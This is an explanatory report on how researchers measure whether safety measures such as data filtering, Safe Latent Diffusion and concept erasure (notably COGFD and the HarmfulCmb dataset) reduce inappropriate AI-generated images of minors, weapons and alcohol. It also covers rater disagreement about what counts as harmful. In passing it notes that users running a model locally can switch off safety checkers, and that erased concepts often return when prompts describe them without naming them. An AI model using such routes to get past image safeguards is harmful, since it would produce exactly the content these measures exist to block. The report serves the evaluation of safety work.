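# Measuring whether safety measures reduce inappropriate AI-generated images on themes such as weapons, alcohol and minors

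## Image generators, safety measures and the rate of inappropriate images

Text-to-image models such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion, Flux and Google's Nano Banana produce pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. Together, such systems serve billions of users. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, many taken from the web, which contain violence, pornography and other material that developers do not want their products to reproduce. Filtering such large collections exhaustively remains difficult, according to *VisualErase* (2026), a paper on removing unwanted content from trained models. Developers therefore add safety measures. To test whether a measure works, researchers generate many images with and without it and count those that a person or a program classifies as inappropriate.

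Pornography and gore have received most of this attention. Pictures of a child with a glass of wine or a teenager with a gun are a harder case, partly because of how the models work and partly because of what people object to in them.

### From noise to picture

Most published experiments on the subject use diffusion models, very often a version of Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify. Generation begins with random noise. The model has been trained to estimate how much noise an image contains, and where. At each step, the program subtracts a small part of the noise the model estimates in the current image. After about fifty steps, the noise is gone and an image remains. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) explains that many small steps are necessary because removing all the noise at once is extremely hard. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed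 version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

A text encoder converts the words of the prompt into lists of numbers, and cross-attention layers link those numbers to regions of the picture. At every step, the model makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt and one without it. The program subtracts the estimate without the prompt from the one with it, multiplies the difference by a number greater than one, and adds the result to the estimate without the prompt. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, pushes the picture towards the prompt. Some safety measures use the same arithmetic to push in the opposite direction.

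A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. If the model, prompt and settings stay the same, reusing a seed reproduces the same image and changing it produces a different one. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports that a classifier could identify the seed from a finished image with more than 99.9% accuracy, and that seeds affect where objects appear and how large they are. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) compared seeds on prompts that asked for four objects of one kind against a given background. One seed gave a correct image 14 times out of 16, while another did so only 3 times.

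One prompt can give a harmless image with one seed and a harmful one with the next, because the prompt leaves many details open. A request for a family dinner does not specify how old the people look, who sits nearest the wine or whose hand is on the glass. The model fills in these details as it removes the noise. The early steps set the broad layout and the later ones the fine detail, so a difference in the starting noise can change who is holding what. Schramowski and colleagues published a collection of test prompts, with an estimate for each prompt of the percentage of its images that will be inappropriate. Measuring that percentage takes more than one image per prompt.

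Some current generators are instead autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. *Obliviate* (2026) deals with models of this kind. Their images are counted in the same way, although the methods for changing the models are different.

### Where a safety measure can act

The earliest place to apply a safety measure is the training data. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 removed explicit images and trained a new model on the rest, using 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compares this model with the older version 1.4 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from the old model and 417 from the new one. The two models also differ in their text encoders, so filtering may not explain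 the whole drop.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model several times on collections that differed only in size and in their share of unsafe images. They tested the models on a set of mostly adversarial prompts, meant to draw out unsafe images. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe. When none were, the figure was still 16.6%. Weapons made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images but accounted for only 0.8 of the roughly 4 percentage points between the two models. The researchers attribute much of the unsafe output that remained after filtering to the image-generating network itself and its ability to combine concepts. Filtering out images of children with guns may therefore not stop a model from producing them, because it may be able to combine the two from separate images of children and guns.

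A developer can also screen the prompt. Word filters are easy to run, but the link between an offensive prompt and an offensive image is weak. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had three experts label images from several prompt collections. In a collection from the forum 4chan, every prompt scored as highly toxic, and 23% of the images were unsafe. In a collection from Lexica, a site where people share generated images, about 1% of the prompts scored as highly toxic, and 54% of the images were unsafe. An angry opinion often describes nothing a model can draw, and a politely worded prompt can still imply a gruesome scene.

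Other measures work during denoising. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues proposed, makes a third noise estimate at each step from a text that lists unwanted content, and steers the image away from that content wherever the prompt would lead towards it. The standard list includes weapons, drug use and child abuse but not alcohol, though a developer can add words to it. The method needs no training, and an operator can adjust its strength.

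A classifier can check the finished image. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that replaces any image it flags with a black one. Both such checkers and steering during denoising make mistakes, and a user who runs the model on a private machine can switch them off.

That weakness is the main argument for concept erasure, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. A concept, in this literature, is anything an image can show: an object, a kind of person, an act, a style. Five erasure methods recur in the experiments:

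- ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota and colleagues, retrains the model so that the concept's name pushes the noise estimate away from the concept, using a frozen copy of the original model as the guide.
- UCE comes from Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, and calculates new cross-attention weights directly, in under a minute and without training, so that the concept's name leads to something else while the results for a list of protected concepts change as little as possible.
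- CA (concept ablation), which Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) describe in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trains the model to give a broader concept in place of the unwanted one, for instance an ordinary cat when the prompt asks for Grumpy Cat.
- FMN is the method of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, and adjusts the model, sometimes in as little as 30 seconds, until the cross-attention between the concept's name and the picture is as weak as possible.
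- SALUN, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, finds the weights that matter most to the unwanted concept and changes only those.

Concept erasure changes the model's weights, so anyone who has the erased model's weights has no filter to switch off. But Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) found in *EMMA* that erased concepts often reappear in images when a prompt describes them without naming them.

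### Why weapons, alcohol and minors are awkward targets

With all five methods, someone must specify what to erase. Nudity or a particular painter's style can be specified with a word or a name. A picture of a child with a gun is objectionable because it combines two concepts, each of which is acceptable in most pictures. Erasing guns would leave the model unable to illustrate a hunting scene or a war memorial, and erasing children would rule out school photographs and birthday parties.

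Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) stated this problem formally in *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*. A concept combination is several concepts shown together in one image, such as kids, drinking and wine. A theme is the category the image's content falls under, in this case underage drinking. A safety measure should make images of the theme much less likely and leave the model almost as good as before at everything else.

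Erasing a combination of concepts from an image generator is difficult for two reasons. First, many combinations express the same theme (boys with beer as well as kids with wine), so erasing one leaves the others, and nobody has a complete list. Nie and colleagues give the example of Superman, whom a model may still draw from a man, blue tights and a red cape after it has unlearned his name. Second, the model must still be able to draw each concept in the combination, but training against the combination tends to damage those pictures because the model's representations of the whole and the parts overlap. Nie and colleagues also tested erasure on ten themes, several of them about minors, with people judging the images.

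Existing categories of harm fit these themes badly. LlavaGuard, the automatic judge that Friedrich and colleagues used to label their training images, sorts unsafe content into nine categories. One covers weapons and substance abuse together, and none is about age. Yet age often determines whether an image is inappropriate, since a thirty-year-old holding a beer is unremarkable. A generated person has only an apparent age, and viewers can disagree about whether someone looks seventeen or twenty-two. They can also disagree about whether a pistol is real or a toy, or whether a glass holds wine or grape juice. Schramowski and colleagues make the more general point that inappropriateness varies with culture and setting, and that a professional artist and a four-year-old have different requirements.

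### The inappropriate rate

The usual measure is the inappropriate rate, which is the number of images judged inappropriate divided by the number generated. Friedrich and colleagues define their version as the probability that a specified judge will flag an image the model generates from a prompt drawn at random from a specified set. This definition makes clear that a model's rate applies only to a particular set of prompts and a particular judge.

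To evaluate a safety measure, researchers compare the rate of inappropriate images with that of the unedited model, which is the same model without the measure. Suppose the unedited model generates 500 images from 100 prompts with five seeds each, and 200 of them are inappropriate, a rate of 40%. With the safety measure on, 50 of the 500 are inappropriate, or 10%. The absolute reduction is 30 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 30 divided by 40, or 75%. Chen and colleagues use the relative reduction, which they call Erasure Proportion. It is negative when the model produces more inappropriate images with the measure than without it.

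Papers tend to report the relative reduction in their abstracts, which doesn't show how often the model still produces inappropriate images. A fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 4% to 1% are both reductions of 75%, but the first spares users 30 inappropriate images in a hundred and the second only 3. A model that produces a very high rate of inappropriate images may still be unfit for release after a safety measure removes three quarters of them.

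The results for Safe Latent Diffusion are close to those in the invented example. On the 4,703 prompts mentioned above, with ten images per prompt, 39% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images were classified as inappropriate. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 9%, a relative reduction of about 77%. But the automatic classifiers tended to flag harmless images too. Schramowski and colleagues put the false alarm rate at roughly 9%, so many of the images still flagged at the strongest setting may have been harmless.

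Any such figure depends on the choice of prompts, seeds, base model, judge and threshold. The prompts probably matter most. In experiments by Friedrich and colleagues, every model produced about 1% unsafe images on ordinary prompts, whatever its training data, and the models differed only on adversarial prompts. A developer could truthfully report the rate for either kind of prompt. Evaluators also choose how many seeds to use. Chen and colleagues generated one image per prompt for their largest collection and twenty per prompt for their smallest.

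The rate of inappropriate images before any safety measure is applied depends on the base model. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts on 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. Chen and colleagues tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Nie and colleagues tested it on version 1.5. Both models are now old, so a reduction measured on either may not carry over to a recent generator.

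The judge may be a person or a program, and the threshold sets when an image counts as inappropriate, for example at a certain classifier score or when a certain number of raters agree. The threshold can change the count substantially. In the study by Friedrich and colleagues, LlavaGuard alone flagged 1.2% of the training images. When the researchers discarded every image that at least one of four automatic judges had flagged, they removed 14.7%.

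Few studies make the same five choices. Wei and colleagues tabulated how earlier papers had tested concept erasure and found the protocols inconsistent. For example, the original test of CA covered fewer than five objects, while that of UCE covered a thousand artistic styles. Percentages from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, even when they are reported for the same method.

Damaging a model so badly that it can't draw anything recognisable also lowers its inappropriate rate. Researchers therefore also measure benign utility, which is how well the model still produces harmless images that match their prompts. The CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a text, using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) measures how much a set of generated images differs, as a whole, from a reference set, often of real photographs,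 and lower is better. Neither measure perfectly predicts what people like. At the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, FID worsened from 14.4 to 18.8, yet about 64% of users in a study by Schramowski and colleagues rated the quality of its images as equal to or better than that of the originals.

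## An experiment on ten themes, counted by people

Nie and colleagues had people judge whether an image showed, for example, a child drinking alcohol, which neither the CLIP score nor FID was built to recognise. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, introduced an erasure method called COGFD (Concept Graph-based high-level Feature Decoupling) and a dataset of harmful concept combinations called HarmfulCmb. They used the dataset to compare COGFD with FMN, CA, ESD, UCE and SALUN.

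### Ten themes with a hundred combinations each

Five of the ten themes in HarmfulCmb are about minors: underage drinking, underage smoking, underage driving, underage labor and underage weapon use. The other five are drinking and driving, weapons in schools, pregnant women smoking, Muslims with pork, and Muslims drinking alcohol. Each theme has 100 concept combinations, written as short descriptions that also serve as prompts. The underage drinking prompts vary the drink, the occasion and the word for the young person.

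The list of themes does not match Nie and colleagues' statement, in their remarks on limitations, that the dataset so far includes only high-risk content about minors. Drunk driving and smoking in pregnancy, for example, need not involve a minor. A generous count gives six of the ten themes about young people, including weapons in schools because the printed sample descriptions feature students and teenagers.

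The themes also differ in why people would object to them. An image of a child working in a factory shows something illegal in most countries, though a newspaper might want one for a report on child labor. People who object to an image of a Muslim with a pork dish will mostly do so because they find it insulting, as it shows nothing illegal or dangerous. To count such an image, a rater first has to decide that the person is Muslim, presumably from the clothes.

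The researchers used GPT-4 through ChatGPT to write the descriptions. They then entered them into Stable Diffusion, looked at the resulting images and kept only the descriptions whose images showed the intended harmful combination. They repeated this until every theme had 100 descriptions.

Without such screening, the test would overstate every method's success, since a combination that the unedited model cannot draw would count as a successful erasure. But screening does not guarantee that the unedited model draws the theme every time. For example, a description that produces the theme with half of all seeds would have an even chance of passing a check of one image, and would still produce the theme only half the time with new seeds. Nie and colleagues do not say how many images they checked per description or how many descriptions they rejected. Their procedure also excluded combinations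 that Stable Diffusion drew badly, some of which a newer generator may be able to draw if it follows complicated prompts more closely.

### How COGFD finds related combinations

COGFD starts from one combination, such as kids drinking wine, and first looks for others that express the same theme. Two language-model agents, both running on GPT-4, do this. Each agent is a copy of the model with its own standing instructions, and the two exchange messages. One of them, the Generator, receives the theme and the starting combination and produces what Nie and colleagues call a concept logic graph. This is a structured list whose entries are linked by three relations:

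- Conjunction links a combination to the concepts that make it up. Kids drinking wine consists of kid, drink and wine.
- Equivalence links entries with the same meaning, such as kids drinking wine and children consuming wine.
- Inclusion links an entry to others that fall under it. Wine includes red wine and sparkling wine, and kid includes toddler and adolescent.

The other agent, the Reviewer, checks the list for mistakes and sends it back until it finds none. In one printed example, the Generator had listed young people drinking a beverage under kids drinking wine, which would have included non-alcoholic drinks such as lemonade. After the review, the entry specified alcoholic beverages. The program then picks one of the new combinations at random, has the agents build another list from it, and merges the two lists. The researchers used two rounds for HarmfulCmb.

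The logic in these lists is fairly loose. Even after review, the list for underage drinking treats wine and alcohol as equivalent, and places a child consuming alcohol under kids drinking wine, although alcohol is the broader term. This looseness probably helps here, because the lists cover more combinations. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey of erasure methods, warns more generally that COGFD relies strongly on the reasoning of language models and may inherit their biases and limitations. COGFD has no other way to find a combination that GPT-4 leaves out.

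The graph and the test are also less independent than they should be. GPT-4 wrote the test descriptions and built the lists from which COGFD learned what to erase, so the descriptions and lists probably overlap in vocabulary and in the situations they cover. The Generator's instructions include a worked example on underage weapon-using, one of the ten test themes, which lists several ages of child and several types of gun. The example therefore gave COGFD some of the relevant concepts for that theme in advance.

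### How COGFD separates the concepts

Once the graph is complete, COGFD fine-tunes the image model, which means training it briefly on a narrow task. It does this only for the early denoising steps. Nie and colleagues reason that a combination appears when the high-level features of its concepts (their overall shapes and structures) occur in the same image, and that these features form early.

Other research supports the premise. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) examined Stable Diffusion 1.5, the version that Nie's group edited. Its cross-attention maps, which record how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, came close to their final shapes early in denoising. *Diffusion Models Generate Images Like Painters* (2023) reports that disturbing the process early changes an image's content substantially more often than disturbing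 it late.

During fine-tuning, the program compares the model with a frozen copy of the original. It gives both the same noisy image and the same prompt, and measures how far apart their noise estimates are. For a prompt p, the distance D(p) is the sum of these differences over the early steps:

D(p) = Σ ‖ new model's noise estimate − original model's noise estimate ‖

If D(p) is zero, both models begin the picture in the same way. The larger D(p) is, the more the new model differs from the original on that prompt.

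Now take a combination m that consists of the concepts c₁, c₂ and so on up to cₖ. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

L = α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + D(c₂) + … + D(cₖ))

The part with D(m) erases the combination. Its exponential equals 1 when the new model treats the combination as the original did and shrinks towards 0 as the two models diverge, so reducing the loss moves the new model away from the old way of drawing kids with wine. The rest of the formula protects the single concepts. Its exponential also starts at 1, but it grows faster and faster as the new model's treatment of "kid" or "wine" drifts from the original. The number α, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts, and Nie and colleagues set it to 0.1.

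This choice heavily favours protection. Before fine-tuning, every distance is zero and the loss is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1. If D(m) rises to 2 while the distances for the single concepts add up to only 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.014 + 0.946 = 0.96. If those distances add up to 0.3 instead, the loss rises to about 0.014 + 1.215 = 1.23, which is worse than leaving the model alone. Even complete erasure lowers the loss by at most 0.1, and a total drift of about 0.105 in the single concepts cancels that reduction.

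The loss directly protects only what appears in its formula, which does not include adults with wine or children with milk. The formula also does not specify what the model should draw in place of the erased combination, whereas CA trains the model towards a chosen substitute.

In each round of fine-tuning, the program samples several combinations from the graph, looks up the concepts in each, adds up the losses and adjusts the weights of the cross-attention layers only.

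### The count

For each theme, Nie and colleagues erased one combination and tested the model on the other 99, so a method that blocks only the wording it was trained on would do poorly. For underage drinking, they erased the combination of a child and wine, and the test descriptions included teenagers and other drinks. They generated five images from each description, each with a different seed. This made 495 images per theme for each method, or 29,700 across six methods and ten themes. People then checked whether the images matched their themes.

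COGFD resulted in fewer inappropriate images than FMN, CA, ESD, UCE and SALUN in all ten themes. The researchers present the results as ten bar charts without exact counts, and they do not rank the other five methods in the text. They attribute COGFD's lead to the graph, since the other methods had only the one combination and could not find related ones.

COGFD's ten wins out of ten are unlikely to be luck. If all six methods were equally good and the themes independent, the chance of COGFD coming first every time would be about one in 60 million. But the comparison doesn't show whether COGFD is better at erasing concepts or simply had a better list of what to erase. The researchers could have tested this by giving the list that COGFD's agents produced to UCE, which can also erase many concepts at once. The difference matters to someone choosing a safety measure, because a list from a language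 model is easy to produce and could be combined with other methods.

The size of the lead is also unclear, because the vertical axes run from 0 to 80 and are labelled only "Numbers". A value of 80 could mean 80 of the 495 images (16%) or 80% of them (396 images). The label suggests the first, which would mean that even the weaker methods left the theme in about a sixth of the images at most.

The charts have no bar for the unedited model, so readers can't calculate a relative reduction from them. Suppose a method left 80 images on theme. It would have removed 82% of them if the unedited model had produced 450, but only 47% if it had produced 150. Screening the descriptions makes a high starting figure more likely, but Nie and colleagues could have measured that figure with only 495 more images per theme.

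They also do not report how many raters took part, what instructions the raters received or how often the raters agreed. They describe human evaluation in general as subjective and time-consuming, and attribute the dataset's narrow scope to the labour of checking data. It is unclear whether the raters knew which method had produced an image, which could have influenced their decisions on doubtful cases.

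There must have been many doubtful cases, because five of the themes depend on apparent age. A rater who counts everyone who could be underage will count more images than one who counts only obvious children. Erasure could also change how old people look. If the edited model keeps the cocktail but draws a drinker who looks thirty instead of a teenager, the image drops out of the count. The same happens if the model keeps the teenager but replaces the cocktail with orange juice. A developer might be content with either result, but the count does not distinguish them.

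More seriously, the researchers give no figures for how well the models from this experiment drew harmless pictures, so general damage to a model may explain part of a low count. The charts also cover only one erased combination per theme, so the 495 images in each bar give less information than 495 independent trials would. The advantage may not carry over to other models either. *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that applying COGFD to the newer SDXL, with a different set of combinations, raised the share of images that avoided the harmful combination from 22.75% to only 37.57%.

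### What happens to the single concepts

Nie and colleagues measured side effects, but mostly on harmless material. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines 20 common objects with 50 painting styles, such as a cat in sketch style. They erased selected combinations and compared CLIP scores before and after for both the combinations and the single concepts in them.

*CLIPScore* (2021), which proposed the measure for judging image captions, reports that the underlying similarity values generally run from about 0 to 0.4. The scores here appear to be the same values multiplied by 100, so 40 is close to the practical maximum. The unedited model scored 33.13 on combinations and 31.40 on single concepts. After COGFD, it scored 22.38 on combinations and 29.75 on single concepts. It had become much worse at drawing the erased combinations and slightly worse at drawing the individual concepts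 in them.

To express this in one number, the researchers divide the change in the combinations' average score by the change in the single concepts' average score. They call the result the Erase-Retain Score:

Erase-Retain Score = (combination score after − before) ÷ (single-concept score after − before)

Both changes are normally negative, so the ratio is positive, and a higher value means more erasure for the same damage. The averages above give (22.38 − 33.13) ÷ (29.75 − 31.40), or about 6.5. The paper reports 8.19 ± 3.35.

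The two figures can both be correct. The "±" implies that the researchers calculated the score several times, perhaps once for each erased combination, and averaged the results, although they do not describe this step. An average of ratios generally differs from a ratio of averages. For example, two erasures might each lower the combination score by 10.75, while one lowers the single-concept score by 0.9 and the other by 2.4, an average of 1.65. Their ratios are 11.9 and 4.5, which average 8.2, but the ratio of the averages is 6.5. The average of the ratios is higher because dividing by the smaller side effect, 0.9, gives a large ratio.

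The table below gives the same calculation for the other versions of COGFD that Nie and colleagues tried. Image generation runs from step 1000, which is pure noise, to step 0, the finished image. The last column is the ratio of the average falls, calculated from the two columns of CLIP scores.

| Steps used in fine-tuning | CLIP score, combinations | CLIP score, single concepts | Erase-Retain Score as reported | Ratio of the average falls |
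|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 33.13 | 31.40 | – | – |
| 0–250 | 30.97 | 30.24 | 2.78 ± 1.16 | 1.9 |
| 250–500 | 31.05 | 30.09 | 1.66 ± 0.22 | 1.6 |
| 500–750 | 29.57 | 29.90 | 2.75 ± 0.51 | 2.4 |
| 750–1000 | 22.38 | 29.75 | 8.19 ± 3.35 | 6.5 |
| 900–1000 | 24.03 | 30.19 | 8.09 ± 1.49 | 7.5 |
| 990–1000 | 23.09 | 30.05 | 6.9 ± 0.92 | 7.4 |

By either calculation, fine-tuning on the earliest quarter of the steps lowers the combination score by more than ten points, while fine-tuning on any later quarter lowers it by less than four. Scores for single concepts fall by between one and two points in every case. Fine-tuning on just the ten earliest steps out of a thousand produces most of the drop in the combination score. This is good evidence for COGFD's central idea, at least for objects and painting styles.

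The choice among the three early ranges is less clear. Steps 750–1000 rank first of the three by the reported score but last by the ratio of the average falls. The gap between 8.19 and 8.09 is also tiny compared with a spread of 3.35.

The score becomes erratic when a method does little damage to single concepts. If combinations fall by 10.75 points and single concepts by 0.1, the score is 107.5. If single concepts do not change, it is undefined. If they improve by 0.1, it is −107.5, so the best of the three outcomes would rank last. The ratio also does not show how much a method erased. If combinations fall by 1 point and single concepts by 0.1, the score is 10, which is higher than COGFD's even though the model has hardly changed.

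The Erase-Retain Score is more reliable when the single concepts are damaged more. Nie and colleagues also tested COGFD with one relation at a time missing from the graph. Without conjunction, the program cannot look up which single concepts to protect, and their CLIP score dropped to 25.02. The combinations dropped to 20.77, a little lower than with the full graph. Without equivalence, erasure was weaker, and the combinations still scored 27.72. Without inclusion, they scored 24.61. The reported Erase-Retain Scores for these three versions are 1.91, 1.59 and 2.41, almost identical to the ratios of the average falls, which are 1.9, 1.6 and 2.4. The single concepts lost more than three points in each case, so the divisor was reasonably large.

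The researchers also recorded whether the scores for combinations and single concepts fell together during fine-tuning. They report that the correlation was weakest for COGFD and take this as a sign that it separates the two. But even the weakest correlation was strong, since the five coefficients in their chart run from 81.8 to 99.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Correlation also ignores the size of a change. If the combination score fell by ten points and the single-concept score by one, in perfect step, the correlation would be 100 even though the single concepts were barely affected.

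A better test of separation used a classifier trained to recognise the objects and styles in UnlearnCanvas. Nie and colleagues took 100 combinations of an object and a style, and fine-tuned a model to erase each one until the classifier found neither the object nor the style in images of that combination. All the methods had therefore erased their target before the comparison, which makes their side effects easier to compare. The researchers then prompted the models for the same object in other styles, and for other objects in the same style. The figures are the percentages of these images in which the classifier recognised the object or style that the prompt shared with the erased combination.

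| Method | Same object, other styles | Same style, other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| COGFD | 93.7 | 92.2 |
| SALUN | 91.6 | 42.8 |
| UCE | 87.3 | 73.1 |
| CA | 80.9 | 71.8 |
| FMN | 69.4 | 89.7 |
| ESD | 47.5 | 41.1 |

SALUN kept the objects but lost more than half of the styles, whereas FMN did better on styles than on objects. The researchers conclude that these methods tend to erase a combination by removing one of its parts. If the combination were a child and a gun, the model would lose much of its ability to draw one or the other. COGFD lost about five to seven percentage points on both objects and styles.

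COGFD also had little effect on everyday pictures. On COCO30K, a collection of 30,000 images of ordinary scenes, FID rose from 14.55 for the unedited model to 14.91 with COGFD, compared with 15.21 for ESD and 15.73 for UCE. COGFD lowered the CLIP score from 30.90 to 30.74. Most of those scenes are unrelated to the erased combination, so this test would detect general damage to the model more readily than damage to related subjects.

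Nie and colleagues came closest to testing the themes for side effects in a case study where they erased the combination of a child and flowers. In the printed examples, the edited model could still draw children playing and flowers in a vase. But these are a few selected pictures, and a child and a flower are easy to tell apart. Underage drinking may be harder to separate from similar but harmless scenes, such as a child with a glass of juice.

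## How people decide whether an image fits a theme

A rater who looks at a picture of a teenager with a gun has to decide whether the gun is real, whether the person looks under eighteen, whether the scene amounts to underage weapon use, and perhaps whether anyone should object to it. Studies often fold all of this into one verdict, although it involves three separate questions:

- Presence: does the image show a given object, person or act?
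- Theme: does the image as a whole express the theme?
- Harm: would the image hurt, offend or endanger anyone?

One image can get a yes to one question and a no to another, as several of the descriptions that Nie and colleagues published from HarmfulCmb illustrate. They list a teenager with a flare gun under the theme of underage weapon use. A rater can see the flare gun, but boats carry these devices for emergency signalling, so whether it counts as a weapon depends on the definition. A picture of a teenager firing one from a drifting boat shows someone calling for help.

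An image of an underage teenager serving at a bar falls under the theme of underage labor. It will probably contain a young person and alcohol, so a check for objects could not distinguish it from an image of underage drinking. The job may also be legal, since the minimum age for serving alcohol differs between countries and between American states.

Raters may disagree about whether an image shows a girl driving alone. "Girl" can mean a child or a young woman, and a close-up of the driver won't show whether someone is in the passenger seat. In many American states a sixteen-year-old may drive alone, while a British driver must be seventeen. Drinking ages vary more widely. Germany lets people buy beer at sixteen, Britain at eighteen and the United States at twenty-one, so an American rater may consider a nineteen-year-old with a beer underage when a German or British rater would not.

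Another description specifies that the children's guns are real, but raters can rarely tell this from a picture. They could mistake a toy for a real gun or a real gun for a toy. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) repeats an example from OpenAI of a model that draws non-toy guns when the prompt asks for toys. Without instructions on how to count a gun that might be a toy, each rater will make up their own rule.

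People disagree about whether images of Muslims with alcohol are harmful. Some will find a picture of a woman in a headscarf with a cocktail insulting because Islam forbids alcohol. Others will see an adult with a legal drink, and may object more to a rule that treats her differently from other adults than to the picture. In the related theme about pork, one description only has a group of Muslims discussing a meal.

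An image can also be harmful even when nothing in it looks objectionable. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an image depicts from what it enables. It gives the example of a cheerful cartoon poster with unsafe advice about medication, which a rater looking only for forbidden objects would pass.

Presence is usually the easiest of the three to judge, but not always. For *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), two people labelled the same 100 generated images. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 1.00 on whether an image showed a person but 0.56 on whether it showed a flag.

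### Apparent age

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Creţu and colleagues, 2025) gives rules for judging apparent age that would also suit generated images. Two of the researchers labelled 10,000 pictures from the web. They chose "child" if they thought it more likely than not that at least one person in the picture was under 18. They judged from the picture alone, without reading the caption or looking the person up. Drawings and statues of children counted, as did blurred pictures and bodies without a visible face.

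The two annotators disagreed for two reasons. Sometimes one had missed a child in the background, which was easy to correct. At other times they judged someone's age differently, and 63 pictures remained unresolved after discussion. This is a small number, but an ordinary collection of web pictures presumably contains many toddlers and pensioners, who are easy to classify as minors or adults. HarmfulCmb is full of teenagers, who are much closer to the age limit, so disagreements may be more common there.

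Estimates of real people's ages are rough. Clifford, Watson and White (2018), in *Two sources of bias explain errors in facial age estimation*, tested 84 people on passport photographs and found an average error of about eight years. Viewers tended to overestimate the ages of younger faces. Accuracy also varies greatly between viewers. In *Your ID, please?*, a study of young women's faces, some observers came within a year while others were wrong by up to twenty. *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*, however, uses a measure of error that removes bias and finds that people judge young adult faces fairly well, with accuracy declining as faces get older, until about sixty.

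The overestimation of age also affects ratings of generated images, because image models learn what teenagers look like from photographs of real teenagers. If a model draws sixteen-year-olds accurately, many raters may take them for adults, and the count of underage drinkers in its images would then be too low.

Raters also use context to judge age. British rules forbid alcohol advertisements in which prominent people are, or seem to be, under 25, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces them. In a case about the drink White Claw, the ASA ruled against a picture of people whose faces were not visible. The post carried a hashtag about students, whom most viewers would take to be under 25. A school corridor or a prompt containing the word "teenager" can likewise make a person of uncertain age seem younger. A rater who reads the prompt first is therefore likely to count more minors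 than one who sees only the picture.

The answers available to raters also affect the result. Kireev and colleagues had to choose between "child" and "no child". *Data Cards* (2022), a paper on documenting datasets, describes a photo dataset whose annotators could also answer "unknown" for a person's age range, which they did for 42% of the labels. For ASA's *The Depiction of Under 25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* (2026), experts sorted advertisements into green, amber and red. The ASA rated 2.5% of the alcohol advertisements red and 10.8% amber, so the share of problem advertisements is 2.5% or 13.3%, depending on whether amber counts as a problem.

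### How much raters disagree, and who disagrees

The largest study of how different people judge generated images is *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from Google DeepMind. Its dataset, DIVE, was built from 1,000 images, each with its prompt. The 637 raters came from the United States and Britain and were spread evenly over 30 groups that combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each rater scored about 50 images from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), once for harm to themselves and once for how harmful they thought other people would find the image. The averages were as follows.

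| Raters | Harmful to you | Harmful to others |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Aged 18–27 | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Aged 28–43 | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Aged 44 and over | 0.96 | 1.27 |

Harm ratings differed most by ethnicity and hardly at all by age. Every group expected other people to find the images more harmful than they did themselves, and the groups differed less when judging for others. The wording of the harm question therefore affects both the scores and the gaps between groups.

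Differences between groups of raters are small compared with differences between individuals. The probability that a woman gave a higher personal score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Agreement among all raters was only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even the group that agreed most, Black raters aged 18 to 27, reached only 0.33. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image, made from a prompt about a person with schizophrenia, that a Latino man of Generation Z rated 1 and a Latino man of Generation X rated 4.

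Even modest differences between groups of raters can change how many images are counted as unsafe. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety tests by repeatedly drawing five raters from one group and five from everyone else. On the 450 images chosen for possible bias, pools of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 images (5% or 6%) that the other raters passed as safe. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two safety measures with similar results if a different pool judged each one.

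These figures overstate how much people disagree about generated images in general, because Rastogi and colleagues chose images that had divided earlier raters. All six earlier judgements were "unsafe" for 44% of the images in the collection they drew on, but for only 55 of the 1,000 images in DIVE. The prompts include one for a Muslim drinking, but the researchers grouped raters by gender, age and ethnicity, not religion, so the study cannot show whether Muslims judge such images differently.

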